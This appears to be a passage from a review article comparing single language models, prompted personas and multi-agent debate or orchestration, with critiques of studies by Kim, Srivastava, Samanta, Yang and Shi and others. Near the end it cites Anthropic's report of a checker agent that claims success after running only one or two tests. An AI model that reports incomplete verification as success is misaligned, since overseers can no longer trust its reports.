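Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for ones that occur mostly in conversations and near the beginning of sentences. They chose one of these, feature 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. In ordinary text it is active on about one token in 6,000, whereas steering adds it at every token.

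They tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy was 27.1% without steering and 54.8% with a strength of +10. With a strength of −10 it was 23.8%. A rise of almost 28 points on this many problems can't be chance. (Stronger steering in either direction, at ±15, lowered accuracy, so the analysis leaves it out.)

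Adding any feature might improve accuracy just by disturbing the model, so Kim and colleagues also tested 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones on 16 problems each. On average, the conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points more than the non-conversational ones (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). The surprise feature did much better than either set.

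These controls show that not every disturbance would have worked equally well. A typical conversational feature had only a small advantage, which suggests that the surprise feature's effect doesn't come mainly from being conversational. A more useful control would be a feature that marks self-checking but rarely occurs in conversation, such as one for "let me verify".

Changes in the steered traces also suggest that checking helped. At strength +10, each trace contained on average 5.8 more checks of a result against the target, while the largest increase in a conversational behaviour was 2.2 more questions and answers per trace. In Countdown, a player who keeps checking whether an expression reaches the target, and tries another if it doesn't, will solve more problems.

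Kim and colleagues estimate that about 22% of the effect comes through checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They call the rest a direct effect of the conversational feature, but that only means that counts of those four behaviours didn't explain it. Some of it could come from better checks rather than more of them, or from longer traces, since the scores of 27.1% and 54.8% aren't adjusted for length.

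Steering also activated a wider range of features that a model had labelled as related to personality or expertise. This is only weak evidence of distinct experts, because the "expertise" label covers 15,436 of the 32,768 features, including programming terms and financial concepts.

### Training on dialogues and monologues

Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown problems. This small base model had not previously been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. A correct answer earned 0.9 of the reward and the right format earned 0.1, with no reward for conversation.

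Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. The model also began to ask itself questions and express conflict more often. By step 120 it wrote phrases such as "Again no luck" and referred to itself as "we". Perspective shifts became more common until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation barely increased. Checking and backtracking also increased, so we can't tell from this experiment which habits made the model more accurate.

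Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of format from that of content. A larger Qwen model wrote dialogues in which two, three or four personas solved Countdown problems together, as well as monologues solving the same problems. The researchers kept only examples with correct answers, 600 of each kind. They trained one copy of the small model to imitate the dialogues and another the monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. They repeated this with Llama-3.2-3B.

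| Model and training step | First trained on monologues | First trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 28% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 5% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | about 18% | 40% |

According to the LessWrong review, a Qwen model with neither kind of preparation had reached only about 6% at step 40. The review calls this comparison perhaps the strongest piece of evidence in the paper. It also notes that the two Qwen versions ended with almost the same accuracy, while the two Llama versions didn't. The paper's main text reports a lasting advantage for the dialogue version of Llama, but a caption contradicts this by saying that the dialogue and monologue versions of both models eventually converge. For Qwen, then, dialogue seems to have sped up learning without making the final model much better.

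The two sets of examples also differ in more than the number of voices. In the paper's sample dialogue, one persona reaches 20 and notes that the target is 32, and the other replies, "Wait, let me recalculate". The sample monologue goes straight to the right combination and verifies it. If the samples are typical, the dialogues taught the model to recover from a failed attempt and the monologues mostly didn't, which would matter a lot in a game of trial and error. Isolating the effect of several voices would require monologues with the same failed attempts and corrections.

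Kim and colleagues also found that training on Countdown dialogues helped a model learn an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones. They compared this model with one that had no preparatory training, so the benefit might have come from practice at any kind of worked reasoning.

### Whether conversation is the cause

The LessWrong review is mostly favorable. It accepts that the labels measure something real and that dialogue probably helps both reasoning and learning. But it notes that steering can't rule out an internal process that produces dialogue and better reasoning separately. It also lists several explanations that fit the evidence, including that the model represents distinct reasoners internally, or that it has just learned that certain phrases are useful.

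Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on the original study, write in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. That claim is stronger than the data support, because nobody steered either model. The interventions were done on one model with 8 billion parameters and two with 3 billion, using an arithmetic game and a headline task. For the large models, the evidence is the labelled traces and the estimate of a little over 20%.

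The shorter abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML makes a more cautious claim, that training on dialogue speeds up improvement over base models. It drops the comparison with monologues, perhaps only for brevity, but that comparison matters most for the claim about several voices. Neither the review nor the essay reran any of the experiments.

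An example in *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that conversational phrases don't help by themselves. A problem involves 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The total is 5 + 10 + 9 + 3 = 27. An untrained model calculated 27, then wrote "Wait, but the answer is 24... let me check again" several times without finding an error. A version trained on solutions from a group debate did better with less conversation in its reasoning, writing four plain steps and answering 27.

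The most plausible reading of this evidence is that reasoning models benefit from questioning and checking their work, and that this often looks like conversation. Kim and colleagues may be right that a conversational style encourages the checks, but their experiments don't establish that the checks have to come from distinct perspectives. They also didn't run a multi-agent system on the same problems, so the study can't show that a society of thought inside one model does as well as separate agents.

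### Training one model on its own debates

Some researchers have tried to give a single model the benefits of debate by training it on the results of multi-agent debates, then having it answer alone. This supports the claim that one agent is enough only if the trained model reaches the group's accuracy. The model also has to beat one that got similar training without debate to show that debate was responsible.

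Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, use a procedure that needs no answer key:

1. Three agents answer a question. If they disagree, each states why its own answer might be wrong and names a flaw in the reasoning of each of the other two. It may change its answer only if it adds a new reasoning step.
2. This continues until the agents agree or reach a limit on rounds, after which they vote.
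3. The researchers use the group's answer as the target for reinforcement learning of a single model.

The new debate prompt alone cut the rate at which agents switched to a wrong answer without new reasoning, from 28% to 13% on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K maths problems.

For an answer $y$ of length $|y|$ tokens, the reward in training is

$$r = 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(y \text{ matches the group}) + 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct format}) + 0.5\, e^{-|y|/120}.$$

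A well-formatted answer of 120 tokens gets a reward of about 2.68 if it matches the group's answer and 0.68 if it doesn't. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The table shows average accuracy over six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, before and after one round of training.

| Benchmark | One untrained model | Three untrained agents, debate | One trained model |
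|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| GSM8K | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The trained model matched or slightly beat the group on average, although Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K. Some of the ability carried over to other subjects, as training on GSM8K raised ARC-Challenge scores by an average of 2.5 points. A second round of training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

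Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers word by word, worked much less well than reinforcement learning. When Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models on the debate answers, the models' average score on GSM-Plus rose only from 57.5% to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 66.7%.

But both methods used data from debates, so this difference comes from the training method. The reward formula also uses only the agents' answers, not how they argued, and a plain vote could supply those answers too. Srivastava and colleagues also trained models only on questions that had led to at least one round of criticism. These models scored 4.4 points lower on average than those trained on the full set, which included questions that every agent had answered the same way from the beginning. The full set was also larger, but the questions without any debate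 seem to have contributed to the gain.

### Learning to prefer the majority's reasoning

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, make more use of the arguments. Three copies of a model debate each question for two rounds, counting their initial answers as the first. The researchers then train the model to prefer final responses that agree with the majority over those that don't. They again use no answer key.

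Their most successful method for larger models is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes a majority response $y^+$ and a dissenting response $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the majority response becomes more likely and the dissenting response less likely, relative to the original model. Because the formula covers the whole response, the training affects the reasoning as well as the final answer.

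The table shows averages over three sets of maths problems, in percent. Imitation means ordinary fine-tuning on the majority responses.

| Model | One untrained | One after imitation | One after DPO | Untrained group | Group after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 29.4 | 35.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama, 3B | 36.4 | 35.1 | 50.2 | 41.7 | 62.2 |
| Phi, 4B | 45.6 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 57.9 | 61.0 |
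| Llama, 8B | 36.8 | 32.0 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 32.7 | 31.8 | 46.6 | 46.4 | 59.2 |

On average, the trained single model did as well as a debate among untrained copies and scored almost 15 points higher than it did after imitation training. It scored higher than the debate with both Llama models, but lower with Qwen and Phi.

Part of the gain came from learning to give readable answers. The experiment limited responses to 256 tokens, and untrained models often failed to give a readable answer. Before training, Qwen scored 3.8% on a five-option test of common sense, where guessing would give 20%. After joint training on the maths sets, it scored 63.4%. The paper also reports that Qwen gained 16.3 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rising from 0.5% to 16.8%. GPQA normally has four options, so the trained model would still be below the 25% expected from guessing.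 Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persist without the token limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning.

They also ran the control that *Debate, Train, Evolve* lacks, training the same models with a version of DPO that used a vote among the first answers, before any debate. Averaged over four models and two sets of maths problems, this raised single-model accuracy by 5.7 points, while DPO on debates raised it by 13.3. The settings seem to differ from the main experiment's, since the gains for the same models don't match. This is fairly good evidence that debate can provide a better training signal than a vote, although the debates involved twice as many answers per question, so a vote over six answers would have been a fairer comparison.

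Reading other agents' arguments during training seems to have mattered less for solo accuracy. On GSM8K, including those arguments in the training prompts raised the models' accuracy before debate by only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

### Learning from larger models

In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, the student learns from a larger model. Five copies of Qwen3-32B debate each question for up to three rounds. Another model checks their answers against the correct ones, and the researchers keep successful solutions, especially those in which an agent corrected an earlier mistake. They then train students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one of three ways:

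- The student imitates the successful reasoning and the answer.
- The student imitates several different correct solutions to the same problem.
- A separate reward model learns to score individual reasoning steps, and the student learns by reinforcement learning from those scores. The paper calls this process-aware distillation.

Training improved the single agent by 4.8% on average but left it slightly below the debating group. Gains were larger when the test resembled the training data (4% to 6% on average) than when it didn't (1% to 3%). The two imitation methods sometimes had no effect. Process-aware distillation helped more consistently but took much more computation, about 20 hours on eight H100 processors for an 8-billion-parameter student, compared with six hours on one H100 for the simplest method.

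Some student models gained much less than the average. Qwen3-8B rose from 88.2% to 88.6% on GSM8K after process-aware distillation, a gain of about six questions out of 1,319. It reached 88.5% after training on medical questions instead of maths. Differences this small could easily be noise. Student models also tend to improve when they learn from a larger model's solutions, with or without a debate, so the 4.8% gain can't all be credited to the group.

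Two of the paper's comparisons suggest that interaction between agents added little. When Luo and colleagues replaced debate with self-consistency, which involves no communication, Qwen3-8B's gains on GSM8K were about as large as with AgentVerse, where agents communicate, and both were around 0.4 points at most. In another test, a model that learned from its own solutions gained 0.99 points, compared with 1.62 for one that learned from the debates.

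Even when a group discussion is useful for training, much of it may be redundant. In *Overtaught, Underlearned*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar correct solutions from recorded discussions between GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, then trained two small models on one representative of each group. This removed nearly 40% of the training examples, but average accuracy stayed within half a point of the best method that used them all.

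Each student then attempted the training questions alone. It wrote new explanations, based on the recorded discussions, for the questions it missed and for some solutions that the first selection had covered poorly. Training on these added another 4.9 points for one student and 2.5 for the other. The final averages were 74.3% and 66.6%, up from about 51% and 50% before any training. Every method in the comparison learned from the same discussions, so the study can't show whether the discussions were better teaching material than solutions written by GPT-4 alone.

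*MAD-OPD* (2026) includes the baselines that would answer this question. Its students learn from two teachers that debate, two that don't, or the stronger teacher alone. The paper reports that two rounds of debate worked better than none, one or three.

### Training compared with prompting

All these methods change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. The trained model has already learned from thousands of group answers or from a larger model's solutions before it answers alone, so its success doesn't show that an unmodified model could do as well if a user told it to imagine a debate. The same is true of reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1, which learned to question their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, not from a persona prompt.

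Training can still make a single agent the better choice in practice. A company that answers millions of similar questions might run expensive debates once, train a single agent on them, and then pay for only one response per question. Such training would make little sense for an occasional user with an unusual problem.

A group can also run on the improved model, so the training does not make groups obsolete. In experiments by Samanta and colleagues, a single trained model averaged 46.6%, about the same as the untrained group, but three trained copies that debated averaged 59.2%. The group wrote six times as many answers as the single model, so some of that lead probably came from the extra computation.

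## Whether the result changes as models get stronger

Better models improve both a single agent and a group of its copies, so the comparison between them could shift in either direction. Some researchers think only strong models can usefully simulate several perspectives. Others think extra agents help less as models improve. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model could reason well enough alone that a group adds little, even if personas never helped it.

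### Whether personas help only strong models

The idea that personas require a strong model comes from Wang and colleagues, who introduced SPP. With GPT-4, SPP led on all three of their tasks, but it had no such advantage with GPT-3.5 or with Llama2-13b-chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They concluded that "cognitive synergy" emerges only in models at GPT-4's level, and compared this to how children begin to role-play at the age of two or three.

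Llama2 scored exceptionally low with SPP because of a problem that Wang and colleagues call early termination. In their example, Llama2 had to write a Harry Potter story that included the answers to five trivia questions. It listed an AI Assistant and experts on Harry Potter, music, history and medicine, wrote "Start collaboration!" and stopped, as if waiting for a user to reply. Telling it to simulate the participants' dialogue didn't help.

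This is a failure to follow the format, and it doesn't show whether Llama2's personas would have given useful advice. Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain prompt and 45% when it finishes a discussion among personas, but it finishes only one discussion in five. If unfinished answers score zero, its average with SPP is 0.2 × 45% = 9%, which hides the 5-point benefit. GPT-4 had the same problem in the version of SPP with two fixed personas. Wang and colleagues also make the more modest claim that SPP requires a strong ability to follow instructions, which fits the evidence better.

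Three models are also too few to show that an ability emerges with scale. They came from two companies and differed in much more than size. The comparison may have favored GPT-4, because Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt as GPT-4 and the system-message setting that had worked best for SPP on GPT-4. A better test would use many sizes of one model family and report separately how often each model finishes its response.

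Later results don't suggest a threshold at GPT-4's level. In Smit and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-3.5 did better with SPP than with a "think step by step" prompt on two sets of questions and worse on a third. Qwen-3 8B, which is smaller than Llama2-13b, did about as well with SPP as with chain of thought on programming problems. Stronger models don't clearly gain more, either. In Chen and colleagues' study of social bias, a single prompt asking for two groups' perspectives lowered the larger model's accuracy more than the smaller one's. Ferreira and colleagues found that personas tended to do less harm in more capable models, which doesn't show that personas help those models.

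### Gains that shrank on a newer model

There is more evidence on whether extra agents help less as models improve. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, ran three multi-agent methods on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The methods' inventors had reported large gains with earlier OpenAI models. Two of them, MetaGPT and Self-Collaboration, give agents software roles such as analyst, coder and tester. The third is the debate method of Du and colleagues.

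| Method and benchmark | One agent, original | Group, original | Gain | One agent, Gemini | Group, Gemini | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2% | 93.2% | 3.0 |
| Self-Collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% | 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% | 85% | 8 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.8 |

(The paper prints the first gain as 10.7 and the last original gain as 9, but its scores give 20.7 and 8.)

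Some of this decline is unavoidable, since an agent that already scores 93.8% can gain at most 6.2 points. But the groups also eliminated a smaller share of the single agent's errors. MetaGPT eliminated 63% of them in the original results and 31% on Gemini. Self-Collaboration's share fell from 33% to 6%, and debate's fell from 35% to 13%.

The comparison may still exaggerate the decline. The older scores come from the papers that introduced the methods, and researchers tend to publish the settings where a new method does well. Rerunning the methods would probably produce smaller gains even on the original models.

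A question-by-question comparison in the same paper suggests a much smaller change. On about 80% of questions, the single agent and the group were both right or both wrong. When Gao and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, both systems solved more questions, but the number only the group solved stayed about the same, as did the number only the single agent solved. The group's gain is the difference between those numbers, so it can't have shrunk much between the two models.

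The groups also used far more computation. On GSM8K, the debate used about 13 times as many output tokens as the single agent and 35 times as many input tokens, for a gain of 0.8 points. The main exception to the small gains was AIME, a difficult maths competition, where the groups consistently did better. There they used 11 times as many output tokens and 220 times as many input tokens, so a vote with the same amount of computation might have done as well.

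Groups could become less useful as models get stronger, partly because a stronger model starts with more correct answers that discussion can change to wrong ones. In one maths problem, a solver correctly answered 55. A summariser then reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver changed its answer to 28.

### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. (This isn't the group that studied societies of thought.) Their six benchmarks require an agent to use tools over several steps and react to the results. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

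- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the code joins their outputs without a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks the results.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Four benchmarks with nine models give 180 configurations, and the other two, with eight models each, give 80. The table shows average success rates for three of the arrangements, with the benchmarks ordered by how well the single agent did. (Three of the independent scores are calculated from rounded percentage changes.)

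| Benchmark | Task | Single | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
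| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes, so it reports the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis as +80.8% and the fall from 56.8% to 17.0% in Minecraft as −70.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and group designs was −0.3%.

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate jobs. One agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at business operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group used one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although only the crafting was necessary.

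Kim and colleagues report that they matched single agents and groups on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Other figures in the paper suggest that the groups used more computation overall. Centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. Their average success rates were almost the same (46.3% and 46.6%), but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that these groups used about three times as many tokens. If so, the results where groups did worse are more convincing than those where they did better, because the extra computation should have helped them.

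The paper also reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They aren't ratios of wrong answers, since independent groups failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. It's strange that the one design in which agents never communicate has the highest value. On its own, error amplification had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658), but designs with more of it did relatively worse on tasks where the single agent did well (p = 0.022).

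### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The study's best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues derived this from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. They standardised each predictor by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

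Let $a$ be the standardised number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and $s$ the standardised success rate of the single agent. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, the number of agents affects the prediction through

$$0.040\,a - 0.236\,a s = a\,(0.040 - 0.236\,s).$$

More agents raise the predicted success rate as long as the bracket is positive. It reaches zero at

$$s = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.170,$$

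or 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. Kim and colleagues convert this to about 45%. The benchmark averages suggest a slightly higher figure. Weighted by the number of models, they have a mean of 45.6% and a standard deviation of about 12 points, which puts the threshold near 48%.

The statistical uncertainty matters more than this discrepancy. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from about 42% to 54%. If the true value of the 0.040 coefficient were zero, the threshold would equal the average single-agent score on the study's benchmarks, which would be lower for a harder set of benchmarks.

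The raw results don't show a sharp change at 45% either. Of the three benchmarks below it, only financial analysis had a large gain. Workbench had the highest single-agent score, yet decentralised groups did slightly better on it (66.4% against 62.9%).

### How well the regression predicts

To test the regression, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. The usual measure of fit compares the squared errors of the predictions $\hat{y}$ with those from always guessing the average $\bar{y}$:

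$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The full model scored 0.373 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, so it left well over half of the variation unexplained. A simpler model that used only general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents scored 0.360 with 4 parameters instead of 20. That difference is small compared with the variation between the five parts of the data (standard deviation 0.170). The full model also had the worst AIC of the four versions tested, although the paper calls it the best. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The terms that produce the threshold therefore add little when predicting success.

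Despite its large errors, the equation picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for an equation based on capability alone. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. When the researchers applied the equation to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted every time that the hybrid group would be best, but the hybrid group was never the best.

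Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the single-agent score stayed significant after they corrected for similarities between results on the same benchmark (p = 0.004). But that term's coefficient is positive, which means only that all arrangements do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The product $as$ is the term that represents extra agents becoming less useful as the single-agent score rises, and it was no longer significant after the correction. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

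### Why gains seem to fall as baselines rise

Even if agents had no effect at all, a study could find that groups help weak agents and hurt strong ones. Suppose that a single agent and a group both solve exactly half of all tasks in the long run, and researchers test them on two sets of 20 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, so results like these would be common:

| | Single agent | Group | Apparent gain |
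|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | +10 points |
| Second set | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −10 points |

The single agent scored low by chance on the first set, which lowered its baseline and raised the group's apparent gain. It scored high by chance on the second set, which raised its baseline and reduced the apparent gain. A graph of gain against baseline would therefore slope downward even though the group made no difference.

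Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, work out the size of this effect. Let $\beta$ be the true change in gain for each point of ability, and $\lambda$ the share of the variance in measured baselines that reflects real differences in ability. With independent errors, the measured slope approaches

$$\lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda).$$

If true abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and luck has a standard deviation of 11, then $\lambda = 225/(225 + 121) \approx 0.65$. Even if baseline ability had no true effect on the gain, the measured slope would be −0.35, so an agent with a baseline 10 points higher would seem to gain 3.5 points less from a group. With 500 tasks instead of 20, the standard deviation from luck would be only about 2 points, and the false slope would almost disappear.

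This problem is different from the ceiling in Gao and colleagues' results. There, a single agent scored 94%, which leaves little room for improvement no matter how many questions the test has.

The problem is most relevant to a check that Kim and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They used the threshold to predict whether the best of the four groups would beat the single agent in 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and 15 predictions were right. Each score came from only 20 tasks, and picking the best of four noisy scores favors the groups. Yang and Shi simulated 16 comparisons of this size. The threshold predicted the result correctly 74% of the time on average when gains fell with ability, and 60% of the time when they didn't. It got at least 15 of 16 right in only 4% of the first set of simulations and 1% of the second, so the original result probably involved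 some luck.

The regression behind the threshold also included those two benchmarks, so the check didn't use entirely new data. However, an earlier version of the study, covered by the technology news site The Decoder, had only the other four benchmarks, so the researchers may have found the threshold before they ran the check.

### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi then tested the 45% rule on customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Another language model played the customer. The single agent talked to the customer and used the company's tools. In the multi-agent system, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database, and a third gave advice on company policy. For each combination of model and company, each system attempted each of 50 tasks three times.

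To avoid the baseline problem, they compared the group's gain at one company with the single agent's average score at the other two. A lucky single-agent run on the airline tasks lowers the group's apparent gain there but can't raise the single agent's scores for the shop and the phone company, so luck can hide a real slope between the two measures but can't create a false one.

The slope was −0.41, meaning a model 10 points stronger gained about 4 points less from the group. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, so the data are consistent with both a steep decline and no decline. Using each combination's own baseline gave a steeper slope of −0.55, as expected from the formula.

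The size of the gains was much clearer. Across the 12 combinations in this analysis, the group scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44). The table shows some of these combinations.

| Model and company | Single agent | Group | Group conversations that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone | 32.7% | 19.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone | 34.0% | 12.0% | 45% |
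| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano, shop | 68.0% | 44.7% | 16% |
| GPT-5 mini, phone | 77.3% | 66.0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone | 91.3% | 10.7% | 68% |

The 45% rule predicts gains in the first two rows, but the group scored lower than the single agent in both. The rule was right about all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but simply predicting that the single agent always scores higher would have been right about them too. The study's only significant gain came when a different model played the airline's customer. In that setup, GPT-5 nano scored 37.3% alone and 10 points higher as a group.

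The token limit explains much of the loss. Each group could write up to four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's tokens per conversation. Gemini 3 Flash writes little, so its group had about 36,000 tokens for each phone-company conversation, while GPT-5 nano's had 300,000. Over the 13 combinations that passed the study's basic checks, conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. Without the limit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's group matched the single agent on the phone-company tasks, using 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's group still scored 10 points lower than its single agent on those tasks. Yang and Shi didn't remove the limit for combinations above 45%, so the huge losses of strong agents may come more from the limit than from their ability.

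The group also had a design fault. Its orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about 25% of the time. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the main experiment with it. The results are therefore a fair test of this group but only a weak test of groups in general.

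Yang and Shi also tested whether a single context can do a group's work by building one agent that planned each step, checked the plan against company policy and then acted, with the same token limit as the group. On the phone tasks it beat the group by 36.0% to 12.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by 27.3% to 19.3% with GPT-5 nano, and on the airline tasks they tied. It had the advantage of seeing the tool definitions. The extra planning and review didn't make it detectably better than the plain single agent in any of the three comparisons, even though it used about five times as many tokens.

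### Weak models and hard tasks

A low single-agent score can mean that the model is weak or that the task is hard. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% on the phone tasks but 78.7% and 77.3% on the airline and shop tasks, so its low score is due more to the difficulty of the phone tasks than to weakness in the model. We can't directly infer from a threshold based on such scores whether groups will become less useful as models improve, because people may also give better models harder tasks.

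For example, Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, all of which had higher general capability scores than any of the original nine.

| Model | Single | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original nine | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The groups helped these models at least as much as the older ones. With 100 tasks per score, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the individual gains are uncertain, but the results show no sign that stronger models had stopped benefiting from groups. GPT-5.2 had the highest baseline and the smallest gain, which fits the threshold, but the baseline problem would produce the same pattern. A model's general score is a poor guide to choosing a setup, and trying both setups on the actual task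 would be more informative.

Very weak models may not benefit from groups either. Yang and Shi cite *Scaling behavior of single LLM-driven multi-agent systems* (2026), which reports that small models below a certain level of capability fail to collaborate. The benefit of a group could therefore rise with capability before it falls. However, in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of eight models, capability didn't predict how well agents cooperated, even though they were instructed to help and lost nothing by doing so.

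## Long tasks with tools, and systems in use

Most of the experiments so far used questions that fit easily into one context. People also give agents jobs that take hours, such as searching hundreds of web pages or changing a large program. On these jobs, separate agents have some practical advantages that personas can't provide, whether or not the agents reason better.

### What personas in one output can't do

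A model writes an output one token at a time, so three personas that each need ten minutes take half an hour. Separate agents can work simultaneously, but according to Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems*, groups often take longer than one agent because they do so much more work. The guide describes thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit of parallel agents.

Separate contexts also keep out irrelevant material. In the guide's example, a customer support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 irrelevant tokens, which stay in the context during the diagnosis. A second agent could look up the order and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. A persona can't do this, because everything it reads goes into the shared context. Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged reasoning gave weak support to the idea that groups catch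 up when a single agent uses its context badly. But software can also help a single agent by replacing the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and expects it to reduce the need for extra agents.

Separate agents can also have different tools and permissions. For example, the code can give a reviewing agent no way to delete files. Personas in a single output all have access to the same tools, so a reviewing persona can only be told not to delete files. Smaller toolsets may also prevent mistakes, since Anthropic reports that an agent with more than about 20 tools often struggles to pick the right one. A single agent can instead search for tools as it needs them and load only those descriptions, which Anthropic says can cut token use by up to 85%.

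Finally, a separate agent can check a result without having read the reasoning behind it. A critic persona always has the argument for the draft in its context, which may make the draft look more convincing than it should. In Anthropic's design, the checker receives only the finished work, the requirements and the tools to test it. Anthropic says the most significant failure is a checker that reports success after running only one or two tests and seeing them pass, so its guide recommends explicitly telling the checker to run the whole test suite. A fresh context doesn't make the checker fully independent, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Running the tests gives information from outside the model, but a single agent could run them too.

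### Anthropic's research system

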